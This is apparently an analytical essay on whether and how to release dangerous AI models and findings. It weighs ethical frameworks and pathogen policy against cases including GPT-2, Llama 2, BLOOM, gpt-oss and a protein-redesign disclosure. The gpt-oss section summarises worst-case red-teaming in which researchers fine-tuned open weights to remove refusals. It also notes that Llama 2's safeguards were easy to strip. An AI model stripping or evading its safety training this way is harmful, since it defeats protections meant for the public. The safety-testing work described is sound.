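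The flaw-finding model shows why it helps to measure conditions by degree. Publishing the weights after three months instead of on the first day gives hospitals time to repair the worst flaws. By then they have done so, and the risks are more manageable and the evidence is better, even though the model and its possible misuse are the same. A pass-or-fail condition would reflect this improvement only if it moved the model across the threshold.

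The disadvantage of Selgelid's dimensions is that a laboratory can use them to excuse nearly anything. If it has neglected the clinics, it can point to the importance of finding flaws. A developer also has to decide eventually whether to publish, and a rating of "somewhat acceptable" doesn't settle that. The dimensions work better for ranking options than for deciding whether the best one is good enough.

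Release decisions also differ from pathogen funding decisions in their timing. A funder can refuse to support a study before anyone makes the virus, but a laboratory usually decides whether to release a model after building it. A thief or an employee could still copy a withheld model, so minimising the risks includes guarding its weights.

### From recommendations to a funding ban

The US government's policy on dangerous pathogens has moved away from treating ethical principles as matters of degree. In 2014 the government paused funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and Selgelid wrote his analysis for the review that followed. The government's biosecurity advisory board cited the analysis in its 2016 recommendations, which the 2017 guidance largely copied. That guidance also had eight principles, but a project had to satisfy all of them.

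Several of Selgelid's dimensions appeared in the policy in some form. Benefits had to justify risks, there had to be no equally good and safer method, and the institution had to be able to respond to accidents. Justice was one of several values that reviewers should consider. Neither democratic decision-making nor consultation with other countries became a separate principle. Evans also points out that the 2016 version covered pathogens likely to arise naturally, while the 2017 version required only that a pathogen be a "credible" source of a future pandemic, which might include engineered pathogens.

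In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) replaced these rules and later ones with its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines by seven outcomes, including making a pathogen spread more easily, making it resistant to treatment, and recreating an extinct one. The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". If a project might have such outcomes, the researcher and their institution must assess its risks and benefits, and an independent body then reviews the project to make sure it falls outside the ban. The policy requires changes to an experiment that would otherwise be banned, but has no general test of whether a safer experiment would serve the same purpose.

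Reviewers may still have to weigh benefits against harms to decide whether the ban applies, because its definition includes some of that weighing. According to a footnote, some research will help to develop medicines and vaccines, and this benefit "should be weighed" against the possible consequences.

RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies use an objective, transparent framework with defined criteria for identifying the banned research. Selgelid thought something close to this was unrealistic. With clear criteria, researchers would know in advance which experiments they could propose, which they can't know under his framework. But when a policy bans everything in a category, whoever defines the category also decides which experiments are worth the risk.

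The early results support his worry that strict conditions exclude too much. According to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 will remain suspended for now. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The article also quotes Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control of dangerous research, as saying the policy might prove too lax or too strict in practice.

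The policy works mainly by withholding funding, and stopping all such research would take further legislation, as the law firm Jones Day (2026) noted in November. Governments have even less financial control over AI companies, which mostly fund their own models. To stop a company from publishing, a government would usually have to forbid it outright. Selgelid thinks censoring research needs stronger grounds than declining to fund it, so a government that copied the pathogen rules for AI would need a stronger justification than those rules did.

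### Openness in tiers

*Beyond the Binary*, a paper from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes that developers open each model in proportion to how safe they have shown it to be. Most models could still have open weights. If a frontier model exceeds a set safety threshold but would clearly benefit science, only researchers with checked credentials could download it. Two medical databases, dbGaP and UK Biobank, already share sensitive data this way. Other people could experiment with the model in a "sandbox" without receiving the weights, much as under vetted access. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any tier.

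The framework leaves the thresholds to others, mainly government AI safety institutes working with specialists in fields such as biology. It recommends the "safety case", a method used by the UK's institute, in which someone makes precise claims about a system's safety and supports them with evidence and arguments. Even agreement about the evidence may not settle what a government should do. Two reports on AI and biological weapons, one by the US National Academies and one by RAND, both found that AI could not yet fully automate the making of such weapons and that a person would still need considerable expertise. But the reports examined different kinds of AI and differed about the urgency, so one might lead a government to keep watching and the other might lead it to act.

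Small risks of a leak also add up across the tier for approved downloads. If 1,000 researchers receive the weights and each has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking them, there is a 63% chance of at least one leak. Leaked weights would give every attacker the flaw-finding model, whereas a leak from a medical database harms the people whose records are in it. Maintainers who only want to check their code should therefore use the sandbox, while downloads make sense for researchers who need to study the weights themselves.

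The proposal requires developers to justify openness, but it does not require them to justify keeping a restriction that is no longer needed. Özcan and colleagues say that the tiers could change as methods for tracing models improve. A review date would be a simple addition. The laboratory could begin with three months of vetted access and then either publish the weights or explain why not, for example by reporting how many hospitals had yet to install patches. It would have to justify publishing at first, when it knows least, and justify the restriction as evidence comes in. A review date would work less well for a model that helps people to make biological weapons, because a patch may never arrive.

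### Weighing under another name

Karliuk (2023), in *Proportionality principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, explores using proportionality to resolve conflicts between ethical principles for AI, since the usual lists of principles don't make clear which should come first. The commentary proposes tests that include necessity and desirability, and also considers harm to outsiders, such as environmental damage. By that reasoning, the laboratory should ask whether a smaller model that used less energy would find flaws as well.

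A sceptic could say that requiring proportionality resolves nothing. To decide whether a risk is "balanced", the laboratory must weigh the benefit of repaired software against the harm of attacks on hospitals, which is the comparison it wanted help with. People who disagree about how much an attack matters will also disagree about what is proportionate. The doctrine of double effect leaves the same comparison unresolved.

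The best reply is that the earlier questions can exclude some options before anyone does this weighing. Suppose the laboratory looks for alternatives and lists five options, one of which adds a service that scans verified maintainers' code. Assume the service doesn't make an attack more likely.

| Option | Benefit ($ million) | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 900 | 2% |
| Vetted access plus the scanning service | 700 | 0.2% |
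| Vetted access | 500 | 0.2% |
| Vetted access for large companies only | 300 | 0.2% |
| Withholding | 0 | 0% |

Vetted access without the scanning service and access for large companies only are now both unnecessarily restrictive, because each gives up benefits without making an attack any less likely. People at the laboratory can reject both without having to agree on how bad an attack would be. The question about aims is similarly useful, because it stops a laboratory from counting its own sales as a reason to keep the model from hospitals.

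The reply has limits, because the necessity test still leaves three options, and the laboratory can choose between them only by weighing. Real alternatives also rarely match so exactly. If the scanning service raised the chance of an attack from 0.2% to 0.21%, a strict necessity test would no longer exclude plain vetted access, even though the service would bring an extra $200 million for an extra $3 million in expected losses. The laboratory would have to decide how small a difference in risk to ignore, which also requires weighing. Anyone who maximises expected value would reject the two inferior options too, so the necessity test doesn't improve on an expected-value calculation done well.

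Taking the questions in order helps people who would otherwise do the calculation badly. A laboratory that goes straight to the final question may compare only publishing and withholding. At a 2% chance of an attack, publishing is worth $300 million and withholding is worth nothing, and the laboratory may never think of the scanning service, which is worth $640 million when combined with vetted access.

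## A decision matrix for AI disclosure, tested

Malik and ul Haq's Disclosure Decision Matrix is quicker to use than the four legal questions. A developer or review board rates a model or finding on four criteria, then looks up what to do.

| Criterion | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of misuse | Minor harm or inconvenience | Targeted harm, such as financial fraud | Widespread or catastrophic harm |
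| Exploitability | Misuse takes expert skill or large resources | Misuse takes moderate expertise or access | Anyone could misuse it |
| Mitigations | Defences exist and are ready to use | Defences are in development | No known defences |
| Public benefit of openness | High | Moderate | Low, little beyond curiosity |
| **Recommendation** | Full release | Staged release or controlled access | Delay until defences exist |

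The numbers are not in the original, which heads the columns "low", "medium" and "high". Those headings are confusing because a model with few defences against it has low mitigation availability but belongs in the "high" column.

Malik and ul Haq test the matrix on three cases: OpenAI's GPT-2; language models that write code to exploit software flaws; and Llama 2, whose weights Meta published in July 2023.

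| Case | Severity | Exploitability | Mitigations | Benefit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Staged release |
| Exploit-writing models | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Controlled access |
| Llama 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Staged or gated release |

GPT-2 could write plausible fake news and spam, and few tools existed to detect its output. Exploit-writing models produce code that an attacker can often paste and run. Patches exist for some of the flaws this code exploits, but not for those nobody has reported. Llama 2 could help with disinformation and malicious code, and its safeguards were easy to remove. It was also very useful for independent audits.

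### From four ratings to one verdict

The verdicts are sensible, but it is hard to see how they follow from the ratings. Four criteria with three levels each allow 81 combinations, and the matrix has recommendations for only the three in which all four ratings are the same. None of the three cases has uniform ratings. Malik and ul Haq write that the combination of ratings determines the recommended action, but they don't give a rule for deriving the action from the ratings.

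One natural rule is to average the scores. GPT-2 and the exploit-writing models both average 2.5, and Llama 2 averages between 2 and 2.25. If any average from 1.5 to 2.5 means staged release or controlled access, the rule reproduces all three verdicts.

Suppose a model would let anybody cause a catastrophe that nobody can defend against, but researchers would find it extremely useful. It scores 3, 3, 3 and 1, which also averages 2.5, so the rule gives it the same recommendation as GPT-2. Its usefulness to researchers cancels out the difference between targeted harm and catastrophe. Averaging also leads to the middle recommendation for 71 of the 81 combinations, so a developer could usually guess the recommendation without rating the model.

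Another rule is to decide by the worst rating. That would delay the catastrophic model, but it would also delay all three real cases, since each has a 3 for exploitability. In total, it would delay 65 of the 81 combinations, including a harmless novelty that interests only a few hobbyists, because its low public benefit would get a 3. This is an odd result for Malik and ul Haq, who regard disclosure as the moral default.

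Limits on severity might work better. The table below compares two such limits with the simpler rules, using the average wherever the limit doesn't apply.

| Rule | GPT-2 | Exploit-writing models | Llama 2 | Catastrophic but useful model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Staged | Controlled | Staged | Staged |
| Worst rating decides | Delay | Delay | Delay | Delay |
| Delay if severity is 3 | Staged | Delay | Staged or delay | Delay |
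| Delay if severity and mitigations are both 3 | Staged | Controlled | Staged | Delay |

The last rule keeps the original verdicts and also stops the catastrophic model. But the three cases give little reason to adopt it, because all three verdicts come from the middle column, and a rule of always choosing that column would fit them equally well.

Setting any limit of this kind also means taking a moral position. If severity and mitigations are both 3, no benefit can justify release. Many duty theorists would accept that. A consequentialist would object that withholding a model can also lead to deaths, and that the limit applies even if only a handful of experts could misuse the model.

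Ranking the criteria raises similar questions. If severity comes first and the other criteria only break ties, a model that could in theory contribute to a catastrophe counts as worse than a fraud tool that anybody can use and nobody can stop. This is so even if the first model takes rare expertise to misuse, faces good defences and brings great benefits. Such a ranking makes sense only if avoiding the worst outcome matters more than preventing any number of smaller harms.

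A milder version would use the three risk criteria to limit how open the release can be, and use the public benefit only to decide whether to release the model that openly. The harmless novelty could then go online without delay. But most consequentialists would reject this version, because even an enormous benefit could not justify a little more risk.

The paper includes the start of a consequentialist fix, a formula that multiplies the probability of misuse by its severity and by the number of people exposed. Multiplying the three risk ratings in a similar way gives 18 for GPT-2 and the exploit-writing models, 12 or 18 for Llama 2, and 27 for the catastrophic model. This ranks the catastrophic model highest, but the ratings only express an order. A catastrophe is not merely three times as bad as an inconvenience, and level 3 covers both a large cyberattack and instructions for bioterrorism,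 which could have enormously different death tolls. To use the formula properly, the laboratory would need real estimates, so it would have to do the expected-value calculation that the matrix was supposed to help it avoid.

### How much of the ethics survives

All four criteria in the matrix are about consequences: how bad misuse would be, how easy it is, how well people can defend against it, and how much good openness would do. A utilitarian could therefore use the table unchanged without reading the sections on duty and virtue, although Malik and ul Haq present it as the product of all three ethical theories.

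The matrix leaves out most of the duties. It has no row for the presumption in favour of disclosure or for the requirement that developers not put their own commercial interests first. A laboratory would fill in the table the same way whether it was withholding a model to protect its sales or to protect hospitals. Scientific freedom, which the paper counts among researchers' rights, has no row either, and work that merely satisfies curiosity is placed at the lowest level of public benefit.

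A developer could restore the presumption as a tie-breaker, choosing the more open option whenever the ratings fall between two columns. That would explain why GPT-2, halfway between 2 and 3, gets a staged release. Unfortunately, it would also give the catastrophic but useful model a staged release.

Virtue appears only in the advice on using the matrix, which says that laboratories should explain their decisions and that committees of ethicists, security professionals and other experts should do the rating. This is reasonable because prudence and honesty are qualities of the people doing the rating, not of the model. But a verdict from the matrix therefore doesn't have the combined support of three ethical theories.

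A consequentialist would also object that the matrix has no row for marginal risk, so a model gets the same ratings whether it is the first of its kind or the fiftieth. A second objection is that the exploitability rating depends on how the developer releases the model. GPT-2 got a 3 because misuse would have been trivial once the weights were public, and Llama 2 got a 3 because anyone could run it at home. Either model would have been harder to exploit on a monitored service. Rating each release method separately would be better, and would also let the developer compare them.

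The legal scholar Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, proposed a longer list of ten factors. The matrix omits several of them, such as who would suffer the harm, whether it would last, and whether the victims would ever learn its cause or receive compensation. These factors matter if, for example, a village clinic loses its records to an attack and never finds out that a published model made the attack possible. But ten factors with three levels each would produce 59,049 combinations, and Crootof sensibly offers the list as things to consider, without a verdict for each combination.

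### GPT-2 from February to November 2019

Malik and ul Haq rely most on GPT-2, and call OpenAI's initial decision to withhold the largest version "ultimately prescient". The model was trained only to predict the next word of a text, using 40 gigabytes of internet writing, but it could continue a prompt for several paragraphs. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it produced a news story that included a biologist from the University of La Paz.

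OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It released the smallest of four versions and withheld the rest, along with the training data and training code, because it feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released the second version in May, the third in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

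The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics in the field had reacted largely negatively. They said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract media attention. Others suggested that the company rename itself "ClosedAI". Six months later, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) found opinion still divided over whether the decision was a smart precaution or a publicity stunt. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

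The best behind-the-scenes account is Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which is based on 42 interviews with AI researchers and others in the field. A senior OpenAI employee told him that the company worried about misuse but also wanted to make a symbolic gesture. The employee said that if researchers didn't start changing their publishing habits while it still seemed like a joke, they wouldn't be ready when it mattered. OpenAI had also noticed that Google was working on similar text generators and wanted to raise the issue first.

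So OpenAI withheld GPT-2 partly to set a precedent, a reason that had little to do with how dangerous the model was and that has no row in the matrix.

Staging could only work if other people didn't build the same model and publish it. Some of them cooperated:

- In May, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a similar model designed to write fake news, along with software for detecting such text. The team held back the largest version but gave it to researchers who asked by email. According to Shevlane, the security check consisted of the lead author, Rowan Zellers, searching for the person's name on Google.
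- In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had copied the largest GPT-2 and intended to publish it. OpenAI's head of policy explained the dangers to him without quite changing his mind. He gave up the plan after a researcher at another organisation argued that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that AI researchers needed a norm of letting one another be cautious. His copy turned out to be much weaker than the original anyway.

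Others didn't. In August, two graduate students at Brown University published a model about as good as the largest GPT-2. They had used $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, most of it on unnecessary attempts, and one of them thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000. In September, the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model whose output was easier to control.

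Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that about four to seven months passed before a malicious person could download something similar to the full model.

Zellers thought the biggest danger was OpenAI *not* releasing the model, because researchers who couldn't study it couldn't develop defences. His argument is weaker than he thought, since studying a model doesn't always lead to a defence against it. But he was right that OpenAI gave outsiders too little access. It named only four partner groups, and both Zellers's team and the Brown students built their own models partly because they couldn't get what they needed from OpenAI. Giving researchers more access might have kept the full model off the internet for longer.

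### Whether the outcome vindicates staging

OpenAI released the complete model in November, almost nine months after the announcement. Malik and ul Haq say it did so once detection had improved and misuse had remained limited, but they wrongly put the release at six months. At six months, OpenAI released the third version and said it planned to release the largest "in a few months".

The claim about detection is a more serious problem, because the matrix recommends waiting until defences exist. In August OpenAI thought a working detector would probably need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. When it released the full model in November, it reported that its detector caught about 95% of the model's text, which it considered too low to rely on alone. It published the weights partly to help others build better detectors.

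Other things had changed since February. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. A survey by its partners at Cornell University suggested that the full model was hardly more convincing than the version already available, scoring 6.91 out of 10 for credibility against 6.72. The senior employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had also contributed to the decision.

If we re-rate GPT-2 as of November 2019, mitigations might improve from 3 to 2. The ratings are then 2, 3, 2 and 2. Their average is 2.25, which still means a staged release. Even if the absence of known misuse lowered severity to 1, the average would be 2. So the matrix, at least with averaging, doesn't support the full release that Malik and ul Haq present as its successful conclusion. By then rivals had published equivalent models, which made withholding GPT-2 largely pointless, but the matrix can't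 account for that.

The lack of misuse doesn't show that the delay prevented any. Perhaps staging gave people time to prepare, or perhaps GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The second explanation seems more likely to me, because anyone could download the Brown students' model starting in August, and no wave of machine-written propaganda followed. This isn't conclusive, since two or three months is a short time and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

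Delaying a release can be reasonable even if the danger turns out to be small. In February OpenAI didn't know how people would use the model. Publishing the weights could not be undone, so waiting a few months to find out was defensible, though the company was poorly prepared to use the time. In April one member of its policy team warned that they were nowhere near having enough research to make good decisions.

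The attempt to set a precedent had mixed results. Hugging Face and the Israeli company AI21 Labs held back their larger models to match OpenAI's schedule, although AI21 thought the danger was overstated. Google, Microsoft and Facebook later quietly withheld some models. The senior employee predicted in 2020 that within two years it would look very odd that researchers had ever expected to open-source everything, but Meta published Llama 2 in 2023.

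### Llama 2

Meta had been more restrictive with its first LLaMA models earlier that year. According to *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024), they came in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and were licensed only for research, whereas Llama 2 could also be used commercially. *LLaMA* (2023), which introduced the first models, reports that the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3, which was more than ten times larger. Models that small are much easier for people to run on their own computers.

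Malik and ul Haq think a proportional approach to Llama 2 might have involved an application process for researchers, or releasing larger versions in stages. But they also write that Meta could have balanced its open release by investing in monitoring and in tools for tracing where content comes from. This leaves it unclear whether Meta was wrong to release the model openly or only invested too little in these safeguards.

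An application process would have depended on keeping the weights secure. The Stable Diffusion leak that Solaiman describes suggests this is hard. Releasing progressively larger versions is useful if developers can learn about the dangers of the large ones from the small ones, as they could to some extent with GPT-2.

Llama 2 should have been the most informative of the three cases, because it is the only one in which a named developer was more open than the matrix recommends. Learning from it would require knowing whether criminals went on to use the model for anything they couldn't have done already, and what researchers found out by studying it. Malik and ul Haq describe the debate about the release but give no evidence about its results. They promise success rates for attempts to trick the model into misbehaving, but the table they refer to contains only the four ratings, under a heading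 dated 2019, four years before Llama 2 existed.

### Unreliable references

Several of the paper's references are also wrong. Malik and ul Haq twice cite "Emergent Risks in Large Language Models", by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, as evidence that language models can write malware and exploit code. The preprint number in the citation belongs to *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), which is about whether sudden jumps in models' abilities are real, not about malware.

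Three other preprint numbers don't match their descriptions:

- The number for a paper on lessons from deploying open language models, which they cite for the benefits of open release, leads to *LLaMA*. That paper does express the hope that researchers will use the models to reduce problems such as bias.
- The number for a paper on foundation models, which they cite for the dangers of openness without safeguards, leads to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a study of whether models can tell which questions they will answer correctly.
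- The number for a 2022 taxonomy of risks leads to *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). This is a smaller slip, because that report does classify such risks.

The reference for OpenAI's own report on the staged release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), is correct.

Because of these errors, readers can't check the claims by following the references, and a laboratory shouldn't cite the paper as evidence of how dangerous a particular kind of model is. The claims may still be true, and Mythos Preview has since confirmed the one about exploit code.

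Malik and ul Haq hope that industry groups and policymakers will adopt the matrix as a common standard. They do not report any laboratory using it or any test in which someone else applied it. They chose and rated the three cases themselves in 2025, when they already knew how GPT-2 had turned out. A fairer test would have several committees independently rate unreleased models from the same descriptions. If their ratings differed, the levels would need clearer definitions. If their ratings matched but they disagreed about what to do, the matrix would need a rule for turning ratings into decisions, which it currently lacks.

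## The frameworks applied to actual decisions

Malik and ul Haq rated their cases by consequences alone, and every case was about releasing a language model. Four other decisions allow a wider test of the frameworks: two about publishing a model's weights and two about disclosing dangerous findings. In each case, the people responsible published some of their reasons.

| Decision | What everyone got | What only some people got |
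|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, July 2022 | The model's weights, under a licence restricting their use | Nothing more |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | The weights of two models | Nothing more |
| Redesigned proteins, October 2025 | A paper in *Science* | Sensitive data and code, for approved researchers |
| Cryptographic weaknesses, December 2026 | A warning | Further details, for the US government and apparently some companies |

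### BLOOM's charter and licence

BigScience, a collaboration of more than 900 researchers from 50 countries, developed BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. The BigScience Workshop's *BLOOM* (2024) explains that well-resourced organisations develop most such models and often keep them from the public, and it presents BLOOM as a step towards democratising the technology.

The BigScience collaboration wrote an ethical charter, which influenced every stage of the model's training, according to the case study *BigScience* (2022). In the charter, BigScience starts from value pluralism and adopts the Confucian idea of harmony, which presupposes that different parties coexist and depends on the context. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, members explained that they had found virtue ethics, utilitarianism and deontology ill-suited to the project because these traditions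 work towards a unified definition of values, whereas members wanted to welcome differences.

That criticism applies to a utilitarian who counts only pleasure, but not to Ross's theory, which has several basic duties. BigScience's pluralism is also mostly about how people with different values can work together. Under the charter, members aim for consensus, and any of them may object to a value they don't share. This is useful in a group of 900, but it doesn't settle whether the group should publish a model that some members think is dangerous.

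The BigScience charter treats openness and responsibility as intrinsic values, which matter for their own sake. BigScience promised to release its results "on an open basis, taking into account the risks", but did not specify how much risk would justify holding something back. The Montréal Declaration likewise does not specify when prudence should outweigh openness. For uses that nobody could predict, the charter refers readers to the licence and the model's documentation.

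BigScience meant BLOOM's licence to deter people from using the model in high-risk sectors such as law enforcement and health care, or using it to harm, deceive, exploit or impersonate anyone. Danish Contractor, who helped to create the licence, called it an experiment in self-regulation before laws catch up. But *Inside a radical new project to democratize AI* (2022) pointed out that nothing stopped anyone from abusing the model.

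It is hard to tell whether the licence ever restrained anyone. A hospital whose lawyers read the terms and chose another model would leave no trace, and a fraudster could download the weights and ignore the terms. So the licence probably restrained honest users more than criminals. It does badly on the question of suitability as a protection against crime, but makes more sense as a protection against carelessness. BigScience's release strategy, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute also published, was meant to reduce harmful applications and misuse by people who misunderstand what the model can do. A police force that would otherwise trust BLOOM's output might well obey a licence.

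The same strategy gives a reason for publishing the weights. BigScience wanted language communities to be able to study the model after the project ended, whatever their location or affiliation. Vetting people by their academic credentials would have defeated that purpose. A free hosted service might have achieved it with less risk, but somebody would have had to run the service after the collaboration ended.

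An expected-value calculation needs an estimate of the likely harm, and the charter doesn't contain one. A duty theorist would ask what BigScience did to prevent the misuse it foresaw. A licence that criminals can ignore is a small precaution, perhaps enough for a model whose main misuse will be writing spam, but not for one that finds flaws in hospital software. On character, BigScience deserves some credit for admitting in the charter that it couldn't predict every use.

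### Worst-case tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version on 5 August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes the licence as "flexible".

Anyone with the weights can retrain them, so testing only the published version would have missed much of the danger. Before the release, OpenAI researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed a skilled attacker who had a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, which cut refusals almost to zero without making the model less capable. They then trained one version further in biology, with web access, and another on practice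 problems from hacking competitions.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the tests addressed two questions. The first was whether attackers could raise the model to "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking. In biology, "High" means giving novices real help in creating known biological threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

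OpenAI answered no to both questions. In its own tests, the retrained versions generally scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below High. The biology version answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. None of the models completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. On most biology tests, at least one other open model already scored about as well as the published gpt-oss.

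The comparison with other open models is unfair to gpt-oss, because Wallace and colleagues gave only their own model the malicious training. Attackers could retrain the others too, so the scores may overstate the risk that gpt-oss adds. But the researchers may also have underestimated how dangerous gpt-oss could become, because they had little training data and used simple tools. They acknowledge that better tools might draw more capability from the same weights.

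That second problem gets worse with time. The weights OpenAI published in 2025 haven't changed, but attackers can now use them with the tools of 2026. Wallace and colleagues also thought that the best models of the time were well below the level of expert hackers, and eight months later Mythos Preview was finding and exploiting unknown flaws in major operating systems. Their assessment is therefore out of date as a guide to the next open release, though a newer and different model doesn't show that they were wrong about gpt-oss. They warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued.

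OpenAI studied the risks much more closely than the benefits. Its *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) mentions wider access, use in places where data cannot leave the country, and encouraging other countries to build on American AI, but doesn't quantify these benefits. Test scores also don't give the probability of an attack, so anyone calculating the expected value of the release has to estimate most of the numbers themselves. Still, if the marginal risk was as small as OpenAI believed, even modest benefits would justify the release.

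A duty theorist would give OpenAI credit for looking for the danger before releasing gpt-oss. OpenAI also tried to reduce the danger by filtering hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halving some of the biology data. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a similar model trained on the full amount and found that halving the data made no substantial difference. Publishing that result was honest, since it shows that one of OpenAI's own precautions had little effect.

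The company was under some pressure to go ahead. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns to open source roots with new models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2025 that the company had been on the "wrong side of history" by not releasing more open-source AI. In March he committed it to an open model. Staff working on a release their chief executive has already promised need what Hagendorff calls prudence, the ability to recognise their own biases. Three outside groups of experts reviewed the testing method and OpenAI adopted many of their recommendations, which makes the results more credible whatever the company's motives.

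Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute as well as marginal risk, so that a series of small increases doesn't add up to a dangerous level. But the two assessments would support different decisions if a rival had already published a model with High capability. OpenAI didn't face this conflict in 2025 because it found both assessments reassuring, and it didn't explain in its announcements which would take priority.

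### Redesigned proteins and DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer's sequence codes for something dangerous. In a project that began in late 2023, Microsoft researchers and their partners used AI tools to redesign proteins of concern, such as the poison ricin, and tested the results on this software. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, reported that the software missed thousands of the variants. These were computer studies, so they can't establish whether the redesigned proteins would still be harmful.

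Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, explains in the company's *When AI Meets Biology* that the team took its approach from computer security. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, security researchers warn maintainers about a flaw privately and publish the details after allowing time for a repair. The finder often sets a deadline, because a company that could keep a flaw secret for ever would have little reason to fix it.

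The team worked confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to develop patches that improved the detection of redesigned proteins. The paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025, once the patches were in wide use.

All the frameworks support that delay. Publishing immediately would have shown attackers a way past the screening while the companies had no defence. Waiting had a definite purpose and a foreseeable end, and the people asking for secrecy were also fixing the screening. A duty theorist would add that the team owed the companies a private warning in any case.

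The frameworks differ more on what to publish afterwards, and the experts the team consulted were also divided. Some wanted full transparency so that other researchers could repeat and extend the work, and some wanted restraint. The team published the paper but put the sensitive data and code under the control of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant access. IBBIS divides the material into tiers by hazard, and successful applicants sign agreements that include a confidentiality promise.

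This is the most proportionate of the four decisions. The restrictions cover only the hazardous material and increase with the hazard. The arrangement also provides for lifting them when the risks subside, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. It has no fixed review date, though, so an overcautious committee could keep the material restricted longer than necessary.

Leaving the decision to a third party also reduces conflicts of interest. A laboratory that vets its own applicants can turn away competitors or critics, but Microsoft doesn't decide who gets this material. It does fund the service, through an endowment meant to be permanent. This probably makes IBBIS more independent than a yearly grant would, since it doesn't rely on Microsoft to renew its funding.

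Horvitz writes that the committee's review ensures that only legitimate scientists get access, but no committee can guarantee that. He wrote this the week the paper came out, before anybody could know how many applicants the committee would refuse or how many of those refused would deserve access. A capable researcher without a university post might have trouble, because IBBIS asks for an affiliation, which BigScience wanted to disregard. A consequentialist can defend both policies, because wider access to BLOOM led more people to study a general-purpose model, whereas wider access to this material could help someone get past a specific defence.

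### Cryptographic weaknesses without a simple patch

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that internet security relies on. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said there was no immediate threat and supported the government's call for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The weaknesses don't affect the US standards for these methods.

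Two days earlier, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed a discovery that was new, valid and related to algorithms now in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that the agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Some companies also seem to have known more than the public. LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists* reported that Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet security firm Cloudflare, said his firm had received a briefing but couldn't yet share all the details.

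The announcement resembles coordinated disclosure in that private reports came before the public warning, but the repair is very different. Each organisation has to replace the affected cryptography in its own systems, because no single maintainer can patch a weakness in mathematics. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027. Britain's targets are 2031 for the highest-priority services and 2035 for everything else, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

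Secrecy for that long would be hard to justify for an ordinary software flaw, because programmers usually need to know where the flaw is to repair it. Here defenders can move to the new standards without knowing which of the old algorithms is weak. Withholding the details therefore harms them less, although an organisation that can't replace everything at once won't know what to replace first. CNA reports that 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. Publishing a method of attack could expose the rest, along with old messages that eavesdroppers have stored. Temporary secrecy therefore looks right on expected value, even though outsiders can't quantify it.

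The companies also defend testing their models by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) repeats a New York Times report that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend such research. If Goldwasser is right, withholding the methods gives defenders time to switch but can't protect those who don't.

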